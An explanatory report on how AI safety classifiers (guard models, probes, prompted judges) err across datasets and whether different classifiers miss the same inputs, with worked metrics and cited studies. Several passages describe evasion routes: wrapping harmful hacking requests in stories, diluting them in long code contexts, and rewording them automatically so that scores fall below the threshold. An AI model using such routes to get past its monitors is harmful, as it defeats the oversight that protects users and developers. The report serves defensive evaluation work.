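# How Safety Classifiers Fail Across Datasets, and Whether They Fail Together

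## What safety classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier labels text as harmful or harmless, or as misuse or legitimate use. Chatbot companies use safety classifiers to check users' messages and the replies a language model writes, and online platforms use them to check posts and comments. When a classifier flags something, the system may refuse to answer, hide the comment, pass the case to a human reviewer or just record it.

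An input filter checks the user's prompt to a chatbot, and an output filter checks the model's response. An output filter can flag a good refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful thing it is refusing, as OpenAI warns developers in the guide to its moderation service. Some classifiers look only for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals, or for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model will read.

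Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but current training does not make refusals robust enough, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper about protecting Google's own language model. Classifiers provide a second safeguard, and launches now depend on them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He wrote that Anthropic's classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week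 delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called a proactive step not prompted by any particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Four kinds of classifier

Moderation services are probably the most familiar kind of safety classifier. A website sends a text to the service and gets back scores. OpenAI's service returns a yes/no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. Perspective API, a Google service, scores comments for toxicity (roughly, rudeness that drives people out of a conversation). The service will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Small text models that a platform fine-tunes (trains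 further on labelled examples) and runs itself also belong in this group because they do the same job.

Researchers have relied heavily on these services. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) surveyed 223 papers that used Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other toxicity detectors. The other 140 used it to measure toxicity: 50 to study online discourse, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate what language models write or how people attack them. Perspective's errors carry over into the findings of those 140 papers.

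A guard model is a language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. It typically reads a text alongside a list of harm categories and writes out a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's Llama Guard series, built on its Llama models, is the best-known example and checks both prompts and responses. Others differ mainly in the base model and the training data, though much of the field relies on a handful of base models. The research institute Ai2 built WildGuard on a Mistral model, while PolyGuard's developers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 1.91 million pairs of prompts and responses so that it could work in 17 languages. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists two more guard models that descend from the Qwen family, Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard.

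A probe works differently, because it never reads the text at all. When a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. The simplest version in Kramár and colleagues' paper learns a list of weights w and computes

score = (1/n) Σ w · x_j

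where x_j is the activation for token j and n is the number of tokens. So it scores every token and takes the average. The protected model has to compute the activations anyway, which makes probes extremely cheap: Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their best ones at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model costs for the same check.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a text is harmful. It needs no special training, and Kramár and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt mattered little, since eight alternatives brought no significant improvement over their first. Checking every conversation with a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost. Judges are also slower than specialised classifiers. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) ran the same tests on 33 systems from 17 developers and found that,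 on ordinary moderation, the typical specialised classifier answered about five times faster than the typical prompted judge.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can err by letting a harmful input through or by flagging a harmless one. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful inputs and 1,000 harmless ones, and a classifier gives each a score between 0 and 1. Someone then chooses a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an input. The table gives invented but realistic counts for one classifier at three thresholds.

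| Threshold | Harmful inputs flagged (of 100) | Harmless inputs flagged (of 1,000) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 150 | 8% | 15% | 38% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 50 | 20% | 5% | 62% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 10 | 40% | 1% | 86% | 71% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches 80 of the 100 harmful inputs. Its miss rate, the share of harmful inputs it lets through, is 20%. Many papers instead report recall, also called the detection rate, which is the share of harmful inputs it catches, here 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 80 of 130, or 62%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), and is low whenever either of them is low.

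Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts false alarms from 50 to 10 but doubles the number of harmful inputs missed, from 20 to 40. F1 hardly changes, so anyone who saw only F1 would think the two settings equivalent.

Precision and F1 also depend on the share of harmful items in the dataset. If the same 100 harmful inputs are mixed into 100,000 harmless ones and the threshold stays at 0.5, the miss rate is still 20% and the false-alarm rate still 5%. But 5% of 100,000 is 5,000 false alarms, so precision drops from 62% to under 2%. F1 scores from two datasets with different shares of harmful items are therefore not really comparable.

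AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. But a deployed classifier needs a threshold, usually the same one for all inputs. If harmful texts score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.6 in one dataset, while harmful texts score 0.4 and harmless ones 0.1 in another, AUROC is 1 on each, but no single threshold separates harmful from harmless texts in both. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every harmless text in the first dataset and miss every harmful text in the second.

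In real classifiers, allowing a few more false alarms can greatly increase the share of harmful prompts caught. *ExpGuard* (2026) includes a test set of financial, medical and legal prompts. On it, a guard model named Aegis-Guard-D catches 43.5% of the harmful prompts if it may flag 1% of the harmless ones, and 75.4% if it may flag 5%. Whether a classifier looks weak on a subject such as finance can also depend on the false-alarm rate. At 1%, the model does much worse on financial prompts (31.4%) than on medical ones (50.4%), but at 5% it does slightly better on financial prompts (77.1% against 73.0%).

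Where to set the threshold depends on which error is judged worse. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which the false alarm rate on everyday chat and coding requests counted ten times as much as the miss rate. They did so because genuine attacks are rare in Gemini's traffic, and a classifier that kept interrupting ordinary users would be unusable. False alarms on "hard negatives", harmless cybersecurity questions that look like attacks, received a twenty-fifth of the weight given to everyday false alarms. Their prompted judges return a verdict with no score, so they have no threshold to adjust. OpenAI tells customers who rely on its classifier's scores that they may need to recalibrate their thresholds as it upgrades the underlying model.

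### Test datasets, ordinary shift and attacks

Each of these rates is measured on a particular test dataset, a collection of labelled texts. The score depends on where the texts come from, how they are written, what rule the labellers followed, and what share of the texts is harmful.

*BELLS-O* tests input moderation on 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 for each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. The share of harmful prompts, 79%, is far higher than in real chatbot traffic. For most categories, Waibl and colleagues wrote 30 prompts by hand, took 40 from older datasets and had a language model generate 30. They deliberately left out borderline cases. On these fairly clear-cut prompts, the best guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, missed 5.1% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The best prompted judge did nearly as well.

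Writing style unexpectedly affected the results. In the first run, a small Mistral model prompted to act as a judge caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than any other system. The generated prompts had come from another Mistral model, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that the judge was responding to that model's phrasing. They paraphrased the 380 generated prompts, keeping the meaning roughly the same. The judge's detection rate fell slightly, to 94%, while no other system's changed materially.

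Whether a classifier's answer counts as an error can depend on the dataset's labelling rule. OpenAI defines hate as hostility based on things like race, religion or disability, so a hateful rant against chess players is harassment. A classifier that flags the rant is correct on a harassment dataset but raises a false alarm on a hate-speech dataset. In jailbreak detection, Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request as harmless even when it is wrapped in a jailbreak. On their jailbreak datasets, Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. If the rule labelled any prompt wrapped in a jailbreak as harmful, many of those false alarms would count as correct.

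Once in use, a classifier also receives texts unlike those it was trained on. This is an ordinary shift if nobody created the difference to fool the classifier. Prompt length is one example. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts, but Gemini users can paste in whole codebases. The simple averaging probe missed 14% of short harmful requests about hacking, and 99% when the harmful request sat among enough ordinary code to fill the model's memory. The formula above explains much of this, since a request of 30 tokens inside a prompt of 900,000 contributes one part in 30,000 to the average. A more elaborate probe that learns which tokens to attend to still missed 88%. Adding long prompts to that design's training data reduced its misses to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

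An attack is an input that someone has worded or transformed so that the classifier misses a harmful request or the model fails to refuse it. One common approach is to hide the request in a story. Kramár and colleagues had a language model do this with harmful hacking requests, then tested two of their classifiers, a probe and a prompted judge running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both missed 8.6% of the plainly worded requests, but the judge missed 21% of the stories and the probe missed 42%.

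Two classifiers can have identical error rates on one dataset and very different ones on the next. Even a classifier's per-dataset profile, the full list of its error rates, doesn't show whether it misses the same inputs as another classifier. Here the judge misses 21% of the stories and the probe misses 42%. If they fail independently, about 9% of the stories would get past both (0.21 × 0.42). If the probe misses every story the judge misses, 21% would get past both, and adding the probe would gain nothing on this dataset. Error correlation, the degree to which classifiers are wrong together more often than chance would produce, distinguishes these cases. This report covers how safety classifiers' failures vary across datasets and whether different classifiers fail on the same inputs.

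Three views of why classifiers fail lead to different expectations. One is that a classifier mostly learns patterns specific to its training datasets, so it fails wherever new text differs from them. Another is that general ability matters, so a more capable language model will make fewer mistakes nearly everywhere, with or without special safety training. The third is that failures have common causes, such as shared training data, a shared base model or texts that are hard for any classifier, so classifiers from different developers will tend to miss the same things.

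## How failures are measured, by dataset and by shared input

Deciding between these views requires measuring how a single classifier performs on each dataset and counting co-failures, the inputs that two or more classifiers all get wrong. Both measurements are easy to misread.

### Turning a profile into one score

A ranking has to reduce each classifier's profile to one number, and the rule used can determine which classifier ranks first. Suppose classifier A misses 10% of the harmful inputs in each of four datasets, while classifier B misses 2% in three of them and 34% in the fourth.

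| Summary | A | B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the four miss rates | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| Pooled miss rate, fourth dataset holds 10% of items | 10% | 5.2% | B |
| Pooled miss rate, fourth dataset holds 70% of items | 10% | 24.4% | A |
| Geometric mean of recall | 0.90 | 0.89 | A, barely |
| Harmonic mean of recall | 0.90 | 0.87 | A |
| Miss rate on the worst dataset | 10% | 34% | A, by far |

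Pooling combines all the inputs before computing the miss rate, so each dataset counts in proportion to its size. If the fourth dataset holds a tenth of the items and the others hold 30% each, B's pooled miss rate is 3 × 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 34% = 5.2%, about half of A's. If the fourth dataset held most of the items instead, B's pooled rate could be more than twice A's, though neither classifier had changed. The size of a dataset often depends on how much text its creators could afford to collect and label, so a pooled rate means little unless the dataset sizes happen to match the mix of traffic a classifier will face.

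The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so one low score lowers it more than one high score raises it. B's recall is 0.98 on three datasets and 0.66 on the fourth, which gives 4/(3/0.98 + 1/0.66) = 0.87. That is a fairly mild penalty for missing a third of one kind of harmful input, and only the worst-dataset row shows the full drop. That row is the most relevant if someone may be trying to get past the classifier, since an attacker who finds the weak spot can send only that kind of input. A developer who knows its own traffic can also weight each error by how much it matters, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini.

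Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented GuardBench, a collection of 40 safety datasets, in 2024. They score guard models by F1 on each dataset, which gives a rough profile of each model's failures, although F1 combines misses and false alarms. Their public leaderboard is much coarser. It merges prompts from many sources into one English set of more than 30,000, merges over 33,000 English conversations into another, and adds German, French, Italian and Spanish versions of the prompts. It ranks models by the unweighted average of their F1 scores on these six sets.

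Two thirds of that average therefore comes from prompts in languages other than English. MD-Judge, a guard model from OpenSafetyLab, scores about 86 on both English sets but only 66 to 72 on the other four, and ranks 11th of 15. It would rank fifth if only the English columns were averaged. Readers don't always notice what the average contains. *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, by IBM Research, describes the averages of IBM's own models as scores across the 40 datasets.

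*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* takes pooling further and compares 14 guard models on 79,331 texts merged from four datasets. A dataset of 500 prompts would make up 0.6% of that pool, so a guard model could miss every one of them and its overall score would hardly change.

The testing company Artificial Analysis avoided this problem in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* by giving its datasets equal weight. It ran the comparison in partnership with Nvidia, whose own guard models were included. Of the 7,232 prompts, 5,083 come from ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot, so pooling would have let that dataset supply 70% of the result. With equal weights, F1 still depends on the share of harmful inputs. A classifier that flags every input has an F1 of 2s/(1 + s), where s is that share. It scores 0.13 on ToxicChat, where about 7% of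 prompts are toxic, and 0.62 on XSTest, a hand-written set with 200 unsafe prompts out of 450. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore respectable on ToxicChat but worse than flagging everything on XSTest. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity (the share of harmless inputs let through) separately, and neither depends on the share of harmful inputs.

HiveTrace, a developer of guard models, uses a more careful rule for its GuardRate leaderboard. The score for one dataset is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless inputs passed and the share of harmful inputs caught:

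dataset score = 2(1 − F)(1 − M) / ((1 − F) + (1 − M))

where F is the false-alarm rate and M the miss rate. The classifier that flags everything now scores 0 on any dataset with harmless inputs in it. HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean of the datasets within a group, such as all the jailbreak tests, so that easy sets cannot hide a weak one on the same topic. Finally it takes the geometric mean of the groups, which lies between the harmonic and the plain average in how hard it punishes a weak entry.

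Even this rule leaves the choice of groups open, and that choice can affect the results as much as the averaging method. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) scored HiveTrace's own model and 34 others on 19 groups, again with a geometric mean across groups. Their model came third, but it came fifth without three internal test sets that the team had written and used while developing it. Seven of the 19 groups contained only harmful inputs, so a classifier that flagged everything would have had a perfect score on those seven. Oblakov and colleagues report all of this themselves, while most developers report less.

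Measured miss rates are also noisy. If a classifier misses 5 of 100 harmful prompts, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Its worst result across 40 datasets is therefore partly due to chance, and a harmonic mean is sensitive to the same noise because it gives the lowest scores the most weight. HiveTrace does not publish sample sizes or confidence intervals for its leaderboard, and warns that small differences in rank may mean nothing.

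### One threshold for every dataset

A classifier's profile should use the same threshold for every dataset. Choosing the best threshold for each one would make the profile look better than anything the classifier can achieve in deployment, where inputs aren't labeled by dataset and a single threshold has to apply to all of them.

Fixing the threshold exposes failures that re-tuning would hide. Oblakov and colleagues ran their model at a single threshold of 0.5. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in normal spelling, but 26.2% of the same kind of request when they altered the text to look as if it had been typed with the wrong keyboard layout. A higher threshold for the altered requests might well have lowered that rate, but an evaluator could apply it only by knowing the input type in advance.

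A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on one dataset may not do so on another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with the adjustable ones set to block 1% of 805 general instructions. When one safeguard, a probe, was in place, 26% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones got no answer, compared with 8% that the chat model refused on its own.

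AUROC is no substitute for this exercise, and it is even harder to interpret when the datasets are pooled first. The classifier from the previous section had an AUROC of 1 on each of two datasets, though no single threshold worked for both. Pooling equal numbers of texts from the two lowers its AUROC to 0.75, because the harmful texts of the second dataset score below the harmless texts of the first. The drop shows that something is wrong, but not where.

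Pooling datasets can also make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose two datasets are the same size, and 90% of the texts in the first are harmful but only 10% in the second. A classifier scores every text in the first near 0.8 and every text in the second near 0.2, in random order within each, perhaps because it has only learned to recognise the first dataset's style. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset, no better than guessing, but 0.90 on the pooled data. If classifiers learn patterns specific to their datasets, a pooled AUROC can therefore overstate how well they detect harm.

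Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe is a real system that ranked prompts well but failed to block some harmful ones. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. At its fixed threshold, it blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the 100 that an automated attack had reworded, because the rewording had moved their scores into the range the probe normally gives harmless prompts.

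### Counting shared misses

Measuring co-failure requires recording which inputs each classifier misses, as well as how many. If two classifiers each miss 100 of the same 1,000 harmful inputs, they could have missed the same 100, entirely different ones, or anything in between.

| Inputs, of 1,000 | Independent errors (φ = 0) | φ = 0.5 | Same errors (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 10 | 55 | 100 |
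| Exactly one misses | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Both catch | 810 | 855 | 900 |

The error correlation φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated on two lists of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a classifier missed. With miss rates p1 and p2, the covariance of the two lists is P(both miss) − p1·p2, and their standard deviations are √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives φ. Rearranged, that becomes

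P(both miss) = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

If two classifiers each miss 10% of unsafe inputs, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. Both classifiers then miss 1% of these inputs if their errors are independent, and 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5% if φ = 0.5.

If any classifier in a stack can block an input, a harmful input gets through only when all of them miss it. The miss rate of a two-classifier stack is therefore P(both miss). If each classifier misses 10% of harmful inputs and φ = 0.5, adding the second cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. That may justify adding it, but if the misses were independent, the rate would fall to 1%.

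Overlapping errors make a stack miss more harmful inputs, but they reduce its false alarms. A stack flags a harmless input if either classifier does. If each flags 10% of harmless inputs, the stack flags 19% when their errors are independent and 14.5% when φ = 0.5. Because overlap has opposite effects on the two kinds of input, φ should be calculated separately for each. A single φ over all errors combines these effects and also depends on how many harmful and harmless inputs the test set contains.

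The formula applies only if both classifiers saw the same text, which Alotaibi and Ahmed note is easy for researchers to lose track of. If researchers attack each safeguard separately and correlate which harmful requests get through, the texts differ because the attacker words each request differently for each safeguard. Two safeguards might both let through some version of the same request, while each would have caught the version that got past the other. The correlation would then be high, even though a stack of the two would block both versions. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their own work made this mistake by describing safeguards as failing on the same inputs when the inputs differed.

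Alotaibi and Ahmed ran into another problem when they did run everything on 800 shared prompts. Two of the safeguards had a φ of 1.000 with each other because neither had blocked any prompts, so both records reproduced how often the unprotected chat model gave a harmful reply. It would be odd to call that a shared blind spot, and they recommend always scoring the unprotected model as well to reveal such cases.

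### Why φ is often lower than it looks

A φ of 1 requires identical error records, which is impossible if the classifiers have different error rates. If p1 is the smaller miss rate, the largest possible value is

φ(max) = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

On Kramár and colleagues' hacking stories, the judge missed 21% and the probe missed 42%. Even if the probe missed every story the judge missed, φ would be only 0.61, which a reader expecting a value near 1 could mistake for partial overlap.

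Researchers who compare neural networks with people have a related measure, error consistency, and the same trouble with it. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, applied to two right/wrong records:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both classifiers are right or both are wrong. In the table's middle column, they agree on 55 + 855 = 910 of 1,000 inputs, where independent classifiers would agree on 820. So κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which equals φ, as it always does when the two error rates are equal.

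*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ then equals the probability of copying in a model where the second classifier either copies the first one's result or decides independently with the same error rate. A κ of 0.5 is what we would see if one classifier copied the other on half the inputs and decided independently on the rest.

This interpretation of κ no longer holds when error rates differ. In the story example, κ cannot exceed 0.54, a slightly lower cap than for φ. If one classifier makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does. Klein and colleagues conclude that κ is easy to interpret only between classifiers of similar accuracy. If the classifiers give scores, a researcher can move one threshold until the miss rates match. This isn't possible with prompted judges that return only a verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two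 Effective Votes*, prefers φ for panels of language-model judges because κ mixes up how common errors are with how dependent they are.

Both measures are also noisy. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, with a true consistency of 0.5 and 400 test items, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide, and wider for classifiers that were nearly always right. They recalculated well-known comparisons of image-recognition models and found that many of the reported differences between models could be due to chance. Noise is a particular problem for good safety classifiers because they make few errors. If two classifiers each miss 20 of 400 harmful prompts, having two or three fewer misses in common lowers φ by more than 0.1.

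### More than two classifiers

For a larger group, researchers often turn the average φ into an effective number of independent classifiers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a paper about language models that grade other models' answers, gives the variance calculation behind the effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation φ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1/n + φ(n − 1)/n). For independent judges, it would be σ²/n. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy.

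At φ = 0.5, two classifiers are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, five to 1.67, and ten to 1.82. Adding more never brings the total to 1/φ = 2. Kohli used this formula on a panel of nine judges and found it equivalent to about two independent ones. A second formula, which does not assume that all pairs are equally correlated, gave nearly the same result. In a more varied group, the average correlation could mislead, for instance by hiding one classifier whose errors differ from the others'.

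The effective number describes averages and is a reasonable guide to voting, but it does not give the miss rate of a stack. For example, three classifiers with miss rates of 10% and φ = 0.5 for every pair have an effective number of 1.5. Raising 10% to the power 1.5 gives about 3%, but the share of harmful inputs that get past all three can differ from this. Here are two ways their errors could fall on 1,000 harmful inputs.

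| Inputs, of 1,000 | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three miss | 10 | 55 |
| Exactly two miss | 135 | 0 |
| Exactly one misses | 0 | 135 |
| All three catch | 855 | 810 |

In both cases, each classifier misses 100 inputs and each pair shares 55 misses, so every miss rate and every φ is the same. Yet a stack of all three lets through 1% of harmful inputs in one case and 5.5% in the other. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves more generally that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail at once.

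Chen illustrates the problem with a "common shock", in which all the classifiers miss the same share of inputs and err independently on the rest. If about 5.3% of inputs are missed by every classifier and each classifier misses 5% of the others, each one's miss rate is 10% and φ is again 0.5. A hundred such classifiers would still all miss the same 5.3% of inputs. Under other patterns of error with the same φ, the combined miss rate can keep falling as more classifiers are added.

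Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The prediction matched the observed rate for pairs of language models, but fell further below it as Chen added more. The statistical model assumes that a hidden continuous score lies behind each right or wrong answer, and it needs the correlation between those scores, which was 0.78. An earlier version of the analysis instead used φ, the correlation between the right-or-wrong results themselves, which was 0.53 on the same data. That version found an observed rate 32 times the predicted one.

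The 5.2% comes from models solving problems, so it is no guide to how often safety classifiers all fail together. The rate also depended heavily on the question format. When Chen asked 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each of them right, but when the models had to write their own answers, 10 of the same questions were missed by every model. For safety classifiers, it is more sensible to count the inputs that all of them missed than to infer the number from φ, and to use a test set big enough to make the count meaningful. On a larger multiple-choice science set of 130 questions, Chen found no joint failures, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

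### Hard inputs or a shared weakness

Errors can also be correlated when the classifiers have nothing in common. Suppose two classifiers each miss 2% of an easy dataset and 40% of an equally large hard one, and within each dataset their errors are independent. Each classifier then misses 21% of the pooled data. The two miss the same 0.04% of the easy inputs and the same 16% of the hard ones, which averages to 8.0%. If their errors were independent across the pooled data, they would both miss only 0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4%. The pooled φ is (0.080 − 0.044)/(0.21 × 0.79), or about 0.22.

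That correlation comes entirely from pooling the datasets. An input that the first classifier misses has a 95% chance of coming from the hard dataset, where the second classifier's miss rate is 40%. If the second classifier's two miss rates were swapped, so that it missed more on the dataset where the first misses less, the pooled φ would be −0.22, though errors within each dataset would still be independent. Pooled φ therefore partly measures how similar the two profiles are, which is a good reason to report profiles and co-failures separately and to compute φ within each dataset.

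The pooled number is accurate for traffic that is half easy and half hard, where a stack of these two classifiers would miss 8.0%. It isn't evidence that the classifiers share a flaw, or that replacing one of them would help just because the new one is built differently. A replacement with the same miss rate on each dataset and independent errors would do just as badly, so the replacement would need to do better on the hard dataset.

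Datasets also contain easier and harder inputs, so the same thing happens on a smaller scale inside each one. Researchers have tried to remove the effect of this difficulty in a few ways. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of 100 harmful requests an attack could get past each safeguard in each of three runs. Across the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, which blocked almost everything, the average φ was 0.585. When they controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected chat model, the average fell to 0.171. Most of the apparent shared weakness came from some requests being easier to get answered than others.

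They also fitted a statistical model in which every safeguard has its own general weakness α and every request its own difficulty u:

log-odds that safeguard d fails on request i = α_d + u_i

Failures are independent once these two terms are fixed. The fitted model predicts that φ would be 0.487 if difficulty were the only thing the safeguards shared. The observed φ is 0.585, which leaves about 0.1 for everything else. These figures describe requests, each worded differently for each safeguard, so they can't be used directly in the formula for a stack.

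Kohli used another approach and got a rather different result. The nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had labelled. Kohli sorted the items by how much the people disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept each judge's error rate the same at each level of difficulty but removed any other link between the judges' errors. The average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty accounted for little of the correlation.

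The judges and the tasks differed, but part of the disagreement probably comes from how difficulty was measured. Kohli measured it by what people find hard, and Alotaibi and Ahmed by which inputs succeed against the unprotected chat model. An input can be obvious to people and still defeat every language model trained in a certain way. If difficulty is measured by human disagreement, that input counts as evidence of a shared weakness. If it is measured by the classifiers' own average failure rate, the input counts as a difficult item, and the results no longer show the shared weakness. Better statistics can't settle which measure is right, because difficulty depends on who or what is judging the input. The most informative approach is probably to estimate difficulty from classifiers that share neither a base model nor training data with the pair under test.

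Looking at where classifiers disagree does not solve the problem, because classifiers that all make the same error agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores of a group of judges alone cannot reveal an error that all of them make. Detecting such an error requires an outside source of correct answers.

In safety testing, that source is the dataset's labels, which contain mistakes. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, but 20 of them are harmless. Two good classifiers correctly let those 20 through, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Measured against the labels, both have a miss rate of 6.9%, and their φ is about 0.28 entirely because of the labelling errors. Afrin and Shihab show the same effect for judges that give scores, because noise in the reference answers looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Their remedy is a second set of reference answers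 from an independent source, so that the mistakes of one set do not recur in the other. A simpler check for a safety dataset is to reread the prompts that every classifier missed, since any labelling errors are likely to be among them.

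## The case that classifiers learn their training datasets

Some researchers attribute a classifier's uneven performance across datasets to how it was trained. Training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label. If the harmful examples come from one source and the harmless ones from another, a topic, a layout or a favourite phrase may predict the label as well as the meaning does, and training does not favour the meaning over these features. The classifier will then score well on new examples from the same sources, which share those features, and badly on text from anywhere else. On this account, where it fails depends much more on how the new text differs from the training data than on the capability of the underlying model.

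### Hate-speech detection, 2018 to 2021

Researchers first made this case about hate-speech classifiers between roughly 2018 and 2021. Those classifiers are long obsolete, but their shortcuts were unusually easy to see.

Abuse is rare on social media, perhaps 0.1% to 3% of tweets, so people who build datasets search for topics that attract it. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examines the effect of this on the field's most popular dataset, about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected. Many of its sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and gave it 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labeled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were.

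They also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored an F1 of 85.8 on a nearly random sample of tweets, almost as high as the 87.3 of a classifier trained on tweets from the same dataset. A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data scored 80.5 on tweets from that dataset, but between 53 and 62 on five others. So the drop in F1 depended heavily on how the training data was collected.

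In the same year, *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete) re-ran two systems whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. In both, information from the test tweets had leaked into training. Without the leak, F1 fell below 80%, and on other datasets it fell below 50%. Two users had written 65% of the hateful messages in the training data, so a classifier could do well by learning their style. In tests only on users absent from training, the average F1 across classes was below 44%.

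The loss when the dataset changed ranged from 2 to 30 points of F1 in a comparison of four datasets cited by *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 literature review. Differences in content explain some of that variation. *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge* (2023) reports that Fortuna and colleagues (2021) blamed differing shares of explicit and implicit hate speech.

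Better training data helped classifiers generalize. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, removed harmless examples about topics peculiar to Wikipedia from a training set, and the classifier did better on other datasets without doing worse on its own. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, found that training on several datasets at once gave more robust classifiers, even when the total amount of data stayed the same. One might therefore hope that a large enough mixture would outweigh the peculiarities of any single dataset.

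### Leaving one dataset out

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested that hope on much more recent classifiers. The paper combined 18 datasets into a collection of 105,000 prompts. About 47% were malicious: harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret. The rest included company emails and ordinary requests to chatbots.

The classifiers were probes that read the activations at the last token of the user's message, usually from a late layer. Most used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations to a score between 0 and 1.

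Researchers usually test such a probe by cross-validation. They split all the prompts at random into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes a whole dataset Dᵢ from training:

scoreᵢ = metric(classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

Fomin repeated this for each dataset, after merging two that shared the same set-up, which left 17 rounds.

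| Language model under the probe | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gap at 8.0 to 16.5 points. The four probes look equally good and nearly perfect in cross-validation, but two of them transfer much worse than the others.

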